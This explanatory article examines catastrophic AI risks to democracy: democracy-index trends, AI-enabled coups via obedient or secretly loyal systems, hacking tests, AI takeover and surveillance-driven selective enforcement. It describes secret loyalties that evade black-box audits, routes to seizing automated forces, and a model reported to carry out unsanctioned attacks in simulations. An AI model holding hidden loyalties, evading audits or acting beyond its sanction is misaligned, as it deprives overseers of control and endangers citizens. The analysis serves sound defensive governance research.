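# Catastrophic risks of AI to democracy and how experts assess them

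## What would count as a catastrophe for democracy

Catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to democracy are scenarios in which advanced AI helps to end democratic government in one or many countries, rather than only damaging it. Researchers in AI governance, political science and forecasting have proposed several. In some, a small group seizes a state with automated forces, or an elected leader uses AI to avoid checks by the courts and the legislature. Democracy could also end without anyone seizing power, if citizens lose their bargaining power as machines take over their work, or if fake personas and false material overwhelm elections and public debate. The worst scenarios end in an autocracy that nobody can remove.

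Most of these events have not happened, so the debate is largely about how likely they are and how bad they would be. The answers depend on what democracy consists of and how well it was working before advanced AI arrived.

### What democratic institutions do

A widely used definition of democracy comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries with the help of some 4,200 scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes electoral democracy as a system with free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, and winners who actually hold power. Parties must be able to form and compete, and speech, the media and civil society must be free enough to give challengers a reasonable chance. Liberal democracy also limits the government between elections, through a legislature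 and courts that can check the executive and a rule of law that protects everyone's liberties equally.

Competitive elections let citizens remove a government without violence. In Botswana in 2024, voters ended nearly six decades of rule by one party, and power changed hands peacefully. Legislatures control public money and investigate wrongdoing, while courts can strike down unlawful orders. Rights protect people who might challenge the government, such as journalists and opposition parties. None of this works well unless the public can find out what the government has done and argue about it.

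Attacks on democracy often begin outside elections. Of the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues found becoming less democratic in 2025, 32 had increased censorship of the media and 30 had increased repression of civil society organisations. Only about half had undermined the integrity of elections. A government that has brought the press and the courts under its control can keep holding elections with little risk to its power. V-Dem calls this electoral autocracy, and 46% of the world's people live under it, more than under any other type of regime. Continued elections are therefore weak evidence that a country's democracy has survived.

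### Backsliding, coups, self-coups and lock-in

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, rights and limits on power, usually by an elected government. In El Salvador, for example, President Nayib Bukele's party controlled the Congress, which replaced Supreme Court judges. Bukele then won a second term in 2024 despite constitutional bans on immediate re-election, and in 2025 the Congress abolished presidential term limits. When backsliding turns a democracy into an autocracy, V-Dem's researchers call it "democratic breakdown". They use "autocratization" for any move away from democracy, including an autocracy becoming harsher.

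A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, typically soldiers. Officers took over Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023, and both juntas have since postponed elections. In a self-coup, also called an executive coup, someone already in office illegally seizes extra powers. Tunisia's president, Kais Saïed, did this in 2021. Later elections served to legitimise his rule, and most parties boycotted them.

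Backsliding and a self-coup are hard to tell apart in practice. The distinction depends on whether the leader acted legally, and a leader who has already replaced the judges may get a ruling that everything was lawful. Speed does not reliably distinguish them either. El Salvador's score fell so fast between 2019 and 2021 that Nord and colleagues compare the drop to those that follow military coups.

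Authoritarian lock-in is authoritarian rule so secure that no internal or external force is likely to end it. Backsliding, coups and self-coups are ways into autocracy that might lead to lock-in, but so far they often have not. The Gambia's democracy fell to a coup in 1994 and began to return with a peaceful transfer of power after the 2016 election. Poland and Brazil reversed course after years of backsliding. V-Dem's researchers regard Russia and Türkiye as stable autocracies, but lock-in is a much stronger condition than stability today because it covers the whole foreseeable future.

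### A scale for the damage

Comparing such different events requires a common measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), provides one. It is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The study gave its panel of AI specialists a five-level severity scale that describes each level for ten kinds of harm, including harm to "democratic norms". The table shows the descriptions for democratic norms beside those for physical harm.

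| Level | Harm to democratic norms | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None, or minor violations such as slight irregularities and limited misinformation | None, or minor injuries |
| 2, minor | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3, substantial | Systematic voter suppression and undermining of democratic institutions | 1 to 99 casualties |
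| 4, severe | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths |
| 5, catastrophic | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |

Recent events fit the lower levels fairly easily. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election after accusations of Russian interference, and the country voted again in 2025. If the accusations were right, that was harm at level 2, which was then repaired. Niger's coup belongs at level 4. So does Benin's slower breakdown, in which a president elected in relatively free elections in 2016 turned the country into an autocracy within a few years.

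The top of the scale is harder to interpret. Level 4 mentions no territory, but it most naturally means the takeover of a single state. At level 5, it is unclear whether "global" applies only to democratic collapse or also to lock-in. A permanent dictatorship in one mid-sized country would be catastrophic on the first reading but only severe on the second. This matters because most lock-in scenarios start in one country. On either reading, the two levels differ in how far the damage spreads and whether anyone can undo it, so a brutal junta that falls after six years stays at level 4.

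Level 5 may not be equally severe for every kind of harm. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million that marks level 5 for physical harm. Experts also gave one overall judgement for each risk across all ten kinds of harm, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic too. An expert who expects AI to cause a catastrophe by concentrating power may therefore have had an economic disaster in mind, so the study's probabilities of catastrophe should not be read as probabilities that democracy ends.

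### Tail risk

For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across the five levels, so someone who expected mild harm but feared something far worse could record both beliefs. A survey designed this way can capture tail risk, which is an outcome of low or unknown probability that would do far more harm than the expected course of events. The term refers to the thin end, or tail, of a probability curve.

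Average severity can obscure the risk of extreme harm. Suppose one use of AI is certain to cause harm at level 3, say by making voter suppression routine, while another is equally likely to cause harm at level 1 or level 5. Both have an average severity of 3, since (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 5) = 3. A government that ranked dangers by their averages would treat the two alike, although only the second could lead to global collapse or lock-in.

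An even split keeps the arithmetic simple, but 50% is not a low probability. If a harm has a 95% chance of reaching level 1 and a 5% chance of reaching level 5, the average drops to 1.2. That makes it look milder than a harm certain to reach level 2, even though it carries a 5% chance of catastrophe.

Averaging levels also wrongly treats the steps between them as equal. In the physical harm column, a harm certain to be at level 3 means at most 99 casualties, while an even chance of level 1 or level 5 means more than 500,000 deaths on average. Both have an average level of 3. Nobody has a comparable unit for lost democracy, but if lock-in would affect billions of people for generations, averaging levels would understate that risk too.

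The study's results show a mild version of this pattern. Its experts rated AI-driven concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44) nearly equal in average severity, but put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 18% for concentrated power and 12.8% for false information. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is weak evidence at best.

### How democracy was already faring

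AI's effect on democracy has to be measured against what would have happened without it, and by most accounts democracy was already declining. V-Dem classifies 44 countries, nearly a quarter of the world's nations, as becoming more autocratic, and 18 as becoming more democratic. To be counted in the first group, a country must have yearly falls on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy that add up to more than 0.1 over several years.

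The United States is on it. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which also runs from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. This 24% drop took the country from 20th to 51st place among 179. Nord and colleagues find only six larger one-year falls anywhere since 2000: five in military coups and one in Tunisia's self-coup. The score for Congress's power to constrain the president fell most steeply, from 0.86 to 0.61. The election indicators did not change, because the V-Dem Institute rescores them only in years with national elections. The 2025 figures therefore still reflect the 2024 vote.

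The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of the group that publishes *The Economist*, took a less alarming view of the same year. Its *Democracy Index 2025* describes a stabilisation after eight years of decline, with the United States as a glaring exception. The world average rose from 5.17 to 5.19 out of 10, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides in EIU democracy ranking* (2026). The average is still near its lowest level, since EIU (2025) had called 5.17 a historic low, down from 5.52 in 2006. Even the American decline looks modest in this index, where the country's score fell by 0.2 points to 7.65 and its rank fell six places to 34th.

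The two indices conflict partly because they emphasize different figures. EIU stresses that almost 75% of countries held steady or improved, while V-Dem's researchers stress the roughly one quarter that got worse. But the indices count different sets of countries as getting worse, because EIU compares one year with the next, while V-Dem follows episodes that may have begun years earlier.

The indices also measure different things. V-Dem's liberal index combines elections and the freedoms around them with checks on the executive, so the score falls sharply when a legislature stops doing its job. EIU averages five categories: electoral process and pluralism, functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. The American score for functioning of government fell from 6.43 to 5.71, the lowest since the index began, but this lowered the total by only about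 0.14 because it is one of five categories. High turnout and strong elections kept the rest of the score up. V-Dem and EIU roughly agree on the courts. EIU credits American judges with limiting the damage, and V-Dem's measure of judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

The measured size of a global decline also depends on whether countries are weighted by population. In an unweighted average of V-Dem's 179 countries, the American fall of 0.18 lowers the world score by about 0.001. In a population-weighted average, the same fall lowers it by roughly 0.0075, more than seven times as much. V-Dem's best-known finding, that democracy is back to its 1978 level, uses the population-weighted average, while the unweighted average is back to its 1995 level.

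V-Dem and EIU still disagree in some cases. V-Dem classifies Argentina as autocratizing, while EIU's index places it among the five countries that improved most. Both organisations rely on expert judgement, and experts can differ about the same country.

A third source, International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, falls somewhere between them. It found that stagnation was the most common pattern in 2025 and that most changes were for the worse. Téla Nón's *Relatório Global sobre a Democracia* (2026) reports that 2025 was the eleventh year in a row in which more countries declined than improved. The safest summary of the baseline is a long decline that may be slowing in many countries, with a sudden and severe drop in one very powerful country.

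### Why AI's share is hard to isolate

Democracy indices track changes in democracy but don't identify their causes. On V-Dem's count, autocratizing countries have outnumbered democratizing ones since 2012. The number of autocratizing countries peaked at 50 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release brought chatbots to a mass public, and then fell to 44 as chatbot use grew rapidly. This timing rules out a simple explanation that blames AI, but neither a fall nor a rise over those years would show how chatbots affect democracy.

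A modest effect could also go undetected. If AI lowered a country's score by 0.02 in one year, that alone would not put the country on V-Dem's list. The researchers recalculate past scores every year as they add data, and the count for 2021 rose in the latest edition.

Democracy scores also don't show AI's role separately, because AI would often work through familiar methods. A government that censors the press with software gets the same score as one that does it with clerks. AI can also combine with other causes. For example, a leader might be able to take over only if the legislature is passive and an AI system does the work of officials who would have refused. There would then be no good way to say what percentage of the takeover AI caused, even though it would not have happened without AI.

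Past trends help even less with the worst outcomes. V-Dem's data, which go back to 1789, include only 35 one-year falls larger than the American one of 2025, or 0.14% of the observations. The five coups among the recent cases all needed human soldiers willing to take part. Democracy indexes cannot settle whether AI could remove that need, because the answer depends on how coups work.

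## Coups that use AI systems in place of people

Naunihal Singh argues in his book *Seizing Power* that a military coup succeeds when enough soldiers believe it will. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, summarises this argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Few soldiers want to fight their own army, so most side with whoever looks likely to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce a victory they have not yet won. Sometimes they gather the senior generals, tell them that everyone has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can take over a country this way even if most of the rest prefers the old government, because soldiers who oppose the coup cannot safely find out how many others do too.

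The need for other people's help also protects established democracies. Soldiers there expect one another to uphold the constitution, so an officer who proposes a coup can expect arrest. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group, or even one person, could seize a state without persuading anyone. The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design and can control robots able to replace soldiers, and only part of this technology exists so far.

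### Refusal in South Korea

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to make him lift it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several officers resisted. Starting at 22:46, Colonel Kim Moon-sang three times refused to let the helicopters carrying troops cross Seoul's airspace, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. His refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where it stands. When the head of military counterintelligence ordered the seizure of the election commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues objected. Enough lawmakers reached the chamber to demand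 an end to martial law at 01:02.

Some field commanders delayed orders instead of openly rejecting them, according to Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?*. The special forces commander, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, sent his troops to parliament. But OPB's *South Korea's president faces an impeachment vote* (2024) quotes him as saying that he never passed on the order to drag lawmakers out, which he considered clearly illegal. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) recounts that one brigade commander kept the live ammunition in his own possession. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but would not help arrest its members. A court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison for his part. People can stop obeying partway through an operation, which is hard for plotters to plan around.

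The attempt also failed for reasons other than refusal. Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, and the trial court found that the plan was not very sophisticated, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. That court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection in February 2026, and he was still appealing in July, as Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports. In Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *South Korean general gives a confused account of a failed crackdown*, the army chief blamed haste and confusion. A better-prepared plot might have got past the same officers. But the haste was probably connected to the plot's reliance on people, since a president who briefs his commanders weeks ahead gives them time to object or warn someone.

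If software had controlled the helicopters and the units on the ground, it would have had no fear of prison and no reason to stall. Whether it carried out the order would have depended on rules written months or years earlier. With good rules, it might have refused more firmly than the colonels did. Automation would move the decision from many officers on the night to the few people who set the system's rules beforehand.

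### An illustration: ten commanders or one system

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coup needs ten commanders to comply and that each would do so with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The probability that all ten comply is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If copies of one AI system controlled all ten units instead, and all the copies responded the same way, a 0.2 probability that the system complies would mean a one in five chance that all ten units take part.

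Real commanders don't decide independently. They have similar training, hear the same broadcasts and watch what the others do, and the plotters Singh describes exploit this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the plotters convince everyone they have already won, and that each commander complies 90% of the time if they succeed and 2.5% of the time if they fail. Any one commander still complies 20% of the time ((0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.025) = 0.2). But all ten now comply about 7% of the time (0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.07), so most of the apparent protection from having many commanders disappears even without AI.

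Plotters may not need all ten commanders. If any three were enough and the rest stood aside, ten independent commanders, each with a 20% chance of taking part, would produce a coup 32% of the time, compared with 20% for the single AI system. So the number of separate decisions can't be the whole case against automation. The larger danger is that whoever trains the system can change its chance of taking part. A careful designer could bring that chance close to zero, but a plotter could bring it close to 100% and check the result in simulations before acting, whereas sounding out a general is risky and proves little.

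### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or small group above the law and other authorities. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect people to resist such systems, especially in the armed forces, but they see several ways a leader could still get them. A head of state is often the formal commander of the military, so a demand for loyal systems sounds legitimate. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves legal questions to human operators, so an obedient robot army could look like a continuation of normal practice. In one scenario from their Forethought report, no one needs to be planning a coup when a government facing a foreign rival rushes to deploy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first.

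Davidson told AXRP that a robot army loyal to the president would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text prohibits one.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent operator. The most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, few employees would be able to notice tampering, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty to the next. Eventually a military might buy a product with this loyalty. In 2025 the three researchers thought it would be very difficult to instill a secret loyalty unnoticed in the AI of the time, because doing so took a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it.

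*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an experiment on detecting secret loyalties, which its team gave to research models of three sizes. Auditors tried to find the loyalties through "black-box" tests, which examine a model's behaviour from outside. Detection rates stayed low, although they improved when auditors knew whom the model served. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the tampered examples. The experiment gives good reason to distrust black-box audits, but it doesn't show that anyone could get such a model past a large company's own staff and a military's checks.

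Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading companies, or a government could merge them into one national project. Access could also narrow inside a company as AI replaces the researchers who now need the best models for their work, and as executives exempt themselves from restrictions on everyone else.

Recent evidence on this is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models in hacking ability. AISI put the gap at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and found a narrower gap in later tests, but warned that open models might take longer to match the jumps of spring 2026. A gap of months leaves little time to turn a technical lead into control of a country. Davidson and his co-authors argue, however, that a lead of a few months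 could become enormous once AI speeds up AI research, and that companies already use new models internally well before releasing them.

Each of these conditions makes the others easier to achieve. An executive whose AI researchers openly obey him can have them build secret loyalties into the systems that customers buy. A president with exclusive access to the best AI advisers can ask them how to get obedient systems into the army and whether those systems would support a coup. An AI system with a secret loyalty can also give one person exclusive access to its full abilities by underperforming for everyone else, even though the whole country seems to have the same model.

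### Four ways to take control of armed force

The most direct route is a flawed command structure. The armed forces deploy autonomous weapons that put one person's orders above everything else, and that person orders a coup. This requires no hidden tampering or unusual cleverness. The leader argues publicly for obedient systems, wins the argument, and then has the means to ignore courts and protesters. Davidson thinks a president in this position would use as little visible force as possible, because looking legitimate helps.

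A second route is for someone outside the chain of command to give military AI systems a secret loyalty. The weapons would appear to obey the military until that person gave an order. Davidson thinks this route is much harder technically. The plotters would have to worry that someone might detect the loyalty years later by running a better test on a stored copy of the model. They would also need to control many models, because a modern military would use hundreds of different AI systems in different equipment. Contractors would review many of the designs.

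Hacking would allow a coup even if the weapons had sound rules and no hidden loyalties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that hacking would be very attractive because a cyberattack on an automated army can give the attacker the army's weapons, whereas other kinds of attack only destroy them. Taking over many systems at once would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them and reused the same software, because a single flaw could then open many weapons to attack.

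The last route is to build a private army quickly and in secret. Until now this has been close to impossible, because arms production takes a long time and many workers, and someone usually leaks the plan. In a scenario from the Forethought report, a company has replaced its own employees and built factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture small drones and attack the country's leaders. This route requires automated research, automated factories and a government that fails to notice what they could produce, but unlike the other three routes, it doesn't require the state to have automated its military.

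None of these routes requires control of the whole military. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Davidson says that 10% of an automated force could be enough if it were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Programming military AI to stand aside when the law is unclear would therefore help whoever controlled the loyal 10%, even though it might seem prudent.

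AI could also assist a coup even if humans still controlled the weapons. If most officers relied on the same AI system for strategic advice, plotters could hack it and use it to tell those officers all at once that the coup already had broad support. This would be a modern version of seizing the radio station, and perhaps more persuasive, since each officer would seem to be getting private advice from a trusted source.

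### What AI could do by December 2026

The evidence on hacking has changed the most since Davidson and his co-authors wrote. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December it announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

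The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. They worked out how to do this themselves, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, money would not limit the number of attempts.

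Breaking into this network was still much easier than seizing an army. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching or responding. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without the hacking that should have been required. The network was also small, and the goal was narrow. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

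Tests on real software and hardware give similar results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the company's "hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". OpenAI said before releasing Astra that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

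The table sorts the main capabilities that the coup scenarios need.

| What plotters would need | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI that breaks into a hardened network without human help | Shown in a simulation with no active defenders |
| AI that seizes many defended military systems at once | Not shown |
| A secret loyalty that outside auditors usually miss | Shown in research models |
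| A secret loyalty that survives full audits and military vetting | Not shown |
| Autonomous forces that replace soldiers, widely deployed | Not shown |
| Secret mass production of weapons without human workers | Not shown |

"Not shown" is stronger evidence against a route in some rows than in others. Widely deployed robot forces would be hard to hide, so their absence is good evidence that the first three military routes are not currently available. A secret loyalty that worked would leave no public evidence, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none exist.

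Paying customers can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but the public version has safeguards against cyberattacks that the version in the hacking tests lacked. A small group inside a company with exclusive access to a version without safeguards could therefore have a large advantage over the public, even though both use the same underlying model. That advantage may be brief, because AISI expects open-weight models with comparable hacking ability as early as 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. The spread of such models would weaken any monopoly but also give more people the means to attack.

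### Why a coup might still fail

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated power is not yet a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Rival AI companies could provide such a correction. If several have models of similar strength, one company's systems can inspect another's, and opponents of a coup can get equally good advice. Davidson largely accepts this. In his AXRP interview, he said that even two independent companies would provide much of the benefit. For example, one company's AI could control a robot while the other's had the power to shut it down.

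Competition between AI systems offers less protection against a head of state. The government owns the military's robots and decides what software they run, so a competing AI system could advise the president's opponents but couldn't cancel his orders. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup, which he attributes to manufacturers having no soldiers and armies buying from several suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. Governments can keep buying from several suppliers, but a president who wanted a single obedient one would have a good deal of influence over the choice.

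Another reason for hope is that almost everyone loses from a coup. Workers can strike, officials can stop cooperating, and foreign governments can withhold trade. After one coup in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. But people who share an interest in resisting may still not resist because, as Singh explains, each wants to know what the others will do before taking a risk. AI could also make non-cooperation less effective by replacing the people who refuse to work.

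Running a country without its human workforce is much harder than the coup itself. A few automated battalions might capture a capital, but governing without workers would take machines that can do nearly every essential job. If military automation came first, there could be a period when plotters could take power but still needed the public to govern, and resistance would have its best chance then.

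Militaries also test what they buy, and they already worry about foreign sabotage. Davidson concedes that these defences, together with the complexity of military systems, might make a company-led coup unworkable. But the military may lack the expertise to vet a product made by AI far more capable than its own, especially if only one company understands the technology. Vetting also cannot fix a flawed command structure, because a robot that obeys an illegal order from the president may be working as specified. Someone would have to object to the specification itself, which would be a political dispute as well as a technical one.

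### Takeover by people and takeover by AI

Plotters who relied on AI would risk an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals seize power against the wishes of the people who built them. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that this risk might deter a company from attempting a coup. If its engineers can train a model to have a loyalty hidden from everyone else, they should worry that something in the model is hidden from them too. An executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5% chance of an AI takeover.

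Davidson doubts that this would be much of a deterrent. A company could keep private tests that the model had never learned to pass, and might be reassured by the results. He also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI can scheme successfully for its own ends, because many researchers and AI systems can work together on a secret loyalty, whereas a scheming model has to work out by itself how to pass every test and when to act. But he concedes to Filan that a plotter would have to push his AI into the military faster than his competitors did, and that a company that took the danger of misalignment seriously would hesitate to do that.

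The deterrent therefore depends on what plotters believe. They have some reason to be cautious about current models, because AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a reckless or overconfident leader might go ahead regardless. If his AI turned out to have goals of its own, the coup would end the country's democracy and the AI would then take power from him.

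Takeovers by AI systems and by people using AI have much in common. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares an AI takeover to Chile's 1973 coup, which overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44%. Electoral support did not help him once the military defected. The comparison suggests that a scheming AI might orchestrate a similar coup from a distance. But human officers carried out every step in Chile, and an AI system today would have to persuade, pay or deceive such officers. An automated army would remove that obstacle for both AI systems and human plotters, so limits on autonomous weapons protect against both kinds of takeover.

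Alignment research aims to make AI do what its developers intend. Success would make an AI takeover less likely, but it would not prevent a coup by someone the AI obeys. Public confidence that researchers had solved alignment might even encourage such a coup. Davidson guesses that an AI takeover and a coup of this kind are about equally likely. He ranks AI takeover as the more important problem overall but thinks extra work on preventing coups would do more good, because fewer people are doing it.

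### Rules, audits and shared control

The simplest safeguard in the Forethought report is to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Companies would write these requirements into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave, and into their contracts with governments. AI systems that do research would also refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around a company's security.

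South Korea shows how difficult such a rule would be to apply. Its constitution lets the president declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule against Yoon's declaration. An automated force would have had to decide whether to obey on the night he made it. Human officers reached different conclusions. The legal director of one army corps reported that the declaration was unconstitutional and her corps stayed put, while other units sent troops.

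Davidson and his co-authors consider several ways for AI to handle unclear law, and find problems with each. If a system follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, it gives those people too much power. If it follows its prediction of what a court would decide, the judges could stage a coup of their own. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it might accept a loophole that no sensible person would. Their main recommendation is to test models on a vast range of strange cases before deployment. They also raise the option of a much simpler rule, under which autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens and only human soldiers would deal with an uprising. This rule would avoid most of the constitutional questions, but it might not have protected the National Assembly, because unarmed machines could block a door or carry people out.

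Strict obedience to the law also has a drawback. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. The design of an automated army would determine how it responded to every future constitutional crisis, including those its designers had not considered, and people might later wish they had left those responses undecided.

Other safeguards divide control over the machines. Different officers could command separate groups of weapons, or large operations could need approval from several people. A shutdown switch that didn't depend on the AI's judgement would be a last resort. Governments could also buy from several suppliers, so that no one company could subvert enough weapons to take over. This works only if the suppliers use different AI to design their products, because products designed with the same model could all have the same secret loyalty.

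To find secret loyalties, auditors would need access to a model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it. The 2026 experiment supports this, since data monitoring worked where outside testing mostly failed. Auditors would still depend on complete records from a company whose leaders might be the suspects. The researchers therefore want security measures that also apply to senior executives, such as having several people review every change to the code.

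Davidson and his co-authors propose sharing access to AI so that no one gets too far ahead. They would make AI that is good at strategy widely available, including to opposition parties, give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and put weapons research under several government bodies. More sharing reduces the risk of a coup but can increase the risk from terrorists and hostile states, so the right amount differs by capability. A single national AI project would make sharing harder and leave no independent company to check its work. Even so, Davidson thinks a very carefully designed one could be safer than current arrangements, which place few limits on company leaders or on what a government may demand from them.

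A powerful leader could try to remove any of these protections. The researchers answer that many people who would seize power if it were easy would not spend years dismantling obstacles first, and that some obstacles, such as contract terms, need another party's consent to change. This argument is persuasive about opportunists but less so about a determined head of state, particularly one who has already weakened the courts and legislature that would have to enforce the rules.

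## Elected leaders who use AI to escape their checks

An elected leader can stay in power without soldiers if opponents lose the ability to compete. In this scenario, opposition parties stay legal, newspapers publish and elections take place on schedule. But the government knows what its opponents are planning, finds grounds to prosecute the most effective of them, and no longer depends on officials who might object. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes how government AI systems loyal to a leader could help surveil and censor people, spread propaganda and target opponents, which could end in an executive coup.

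This route needs much less technology than an automated coup. It involves no robot soldiers, and most of the work is reading and sorting records, which AI already does well.

### How the checks could fail

The process could begin with data that the government already holds or can buy. Separate agencies hold tax, health and travel records, and commercial brokers sell data gathered from phones and websites. Until recently, the main protection for most people was that nobody had time to read it all, but AI can read it quickly. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that US immigration authorities now receive taxpayer data from the tax service, health insurance data from the health department and passenger data from airport security. The border agency has also bought data from the online advertising industry. The purpose is immigration enforcement,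 and the article gives no evidence that anyone has used the data against political opponents, but a government that wanted to do that would not have to collect much more.

Another method is selective enforcement, which means applying real laws mainly to opponents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opposition movement has 20,000 candidates, donors and organisers, and 10% of them have broken some rule on taxes, permits or campaign finance. If an investigator needs 50 hours to check each person's records, checking everyone takes a million hours, or a year's work for 500 investigators. If software reads the records and a person spends 15 minutes checking each result, the job takes 5,000 hours, which three people could do in a year. If the software misses nothing, they find all 2,000 people who broke a rule. Government supporters may break the rules just as often, but nobody checks their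 records.

Courts are poorly placed to stop selective prosecution because each judge sees one defendant, who is guilty. Detecting the abuse requires comparing the people the government investigated with the people it left alone, and the government holds that information.

Officials could still refuse to take part, or take so long that the plan fails, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that a large bureaucracy limits a leader even when nobody objects, because getting thousands of people to act takes time. AI could remove both obstacles. In one scenario from Forethought's coup report, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they put his directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts allow the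 plan. Such a president might sincerely want a more efficient government, and many voters might agree with him.

Secrecy would keep other institutions from finding out how a leader was using AI. Governments classify much of their intelligence and military work. Their contracts often forbid AI companies from retaining any data, so the companies have no record of how agencies used their models. Legislators frequently lack both access and technical staff. A citizen who doesn't know that software picked out her tax return can't challenge the selection in court.

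### What an emergency would change

A war, a terrorist attack or a wave of riots could speed up all of this. Agencies that had argued for years about sharing data might connect their databases within days. Prosecutors could focus on groups the government had linked to the threat, and new emergency offences would give them more charges to bring. A leader could defend replacing officials with AI by saying the country could not wait for them. The government would keep more of its activity secret, and judges would hesitate to interfere.

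Even if a legislature let the emergency powers expire, the databases would still be connected and the officials would still be gone. Crises can also strengthen oversight, though usually after the abuse has come to light. In the 1970s, an investigation of American intelligence agencies by the Senate's Church Committee led to a law that put some surveillance under a special court.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

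The best evidence that AI helps governments control unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. Police bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after local unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

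It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Places with a lot of facial recognition could therefore have a lot of unrest even if it works well. To address this, the researchers used weather such as rain and thunder, which affects whether people protest on a given day and which the police cannot choose. If the technology suppresses unrest, weather that favours protest should lead to less unrest in places where the police have already bought more facial recognition.

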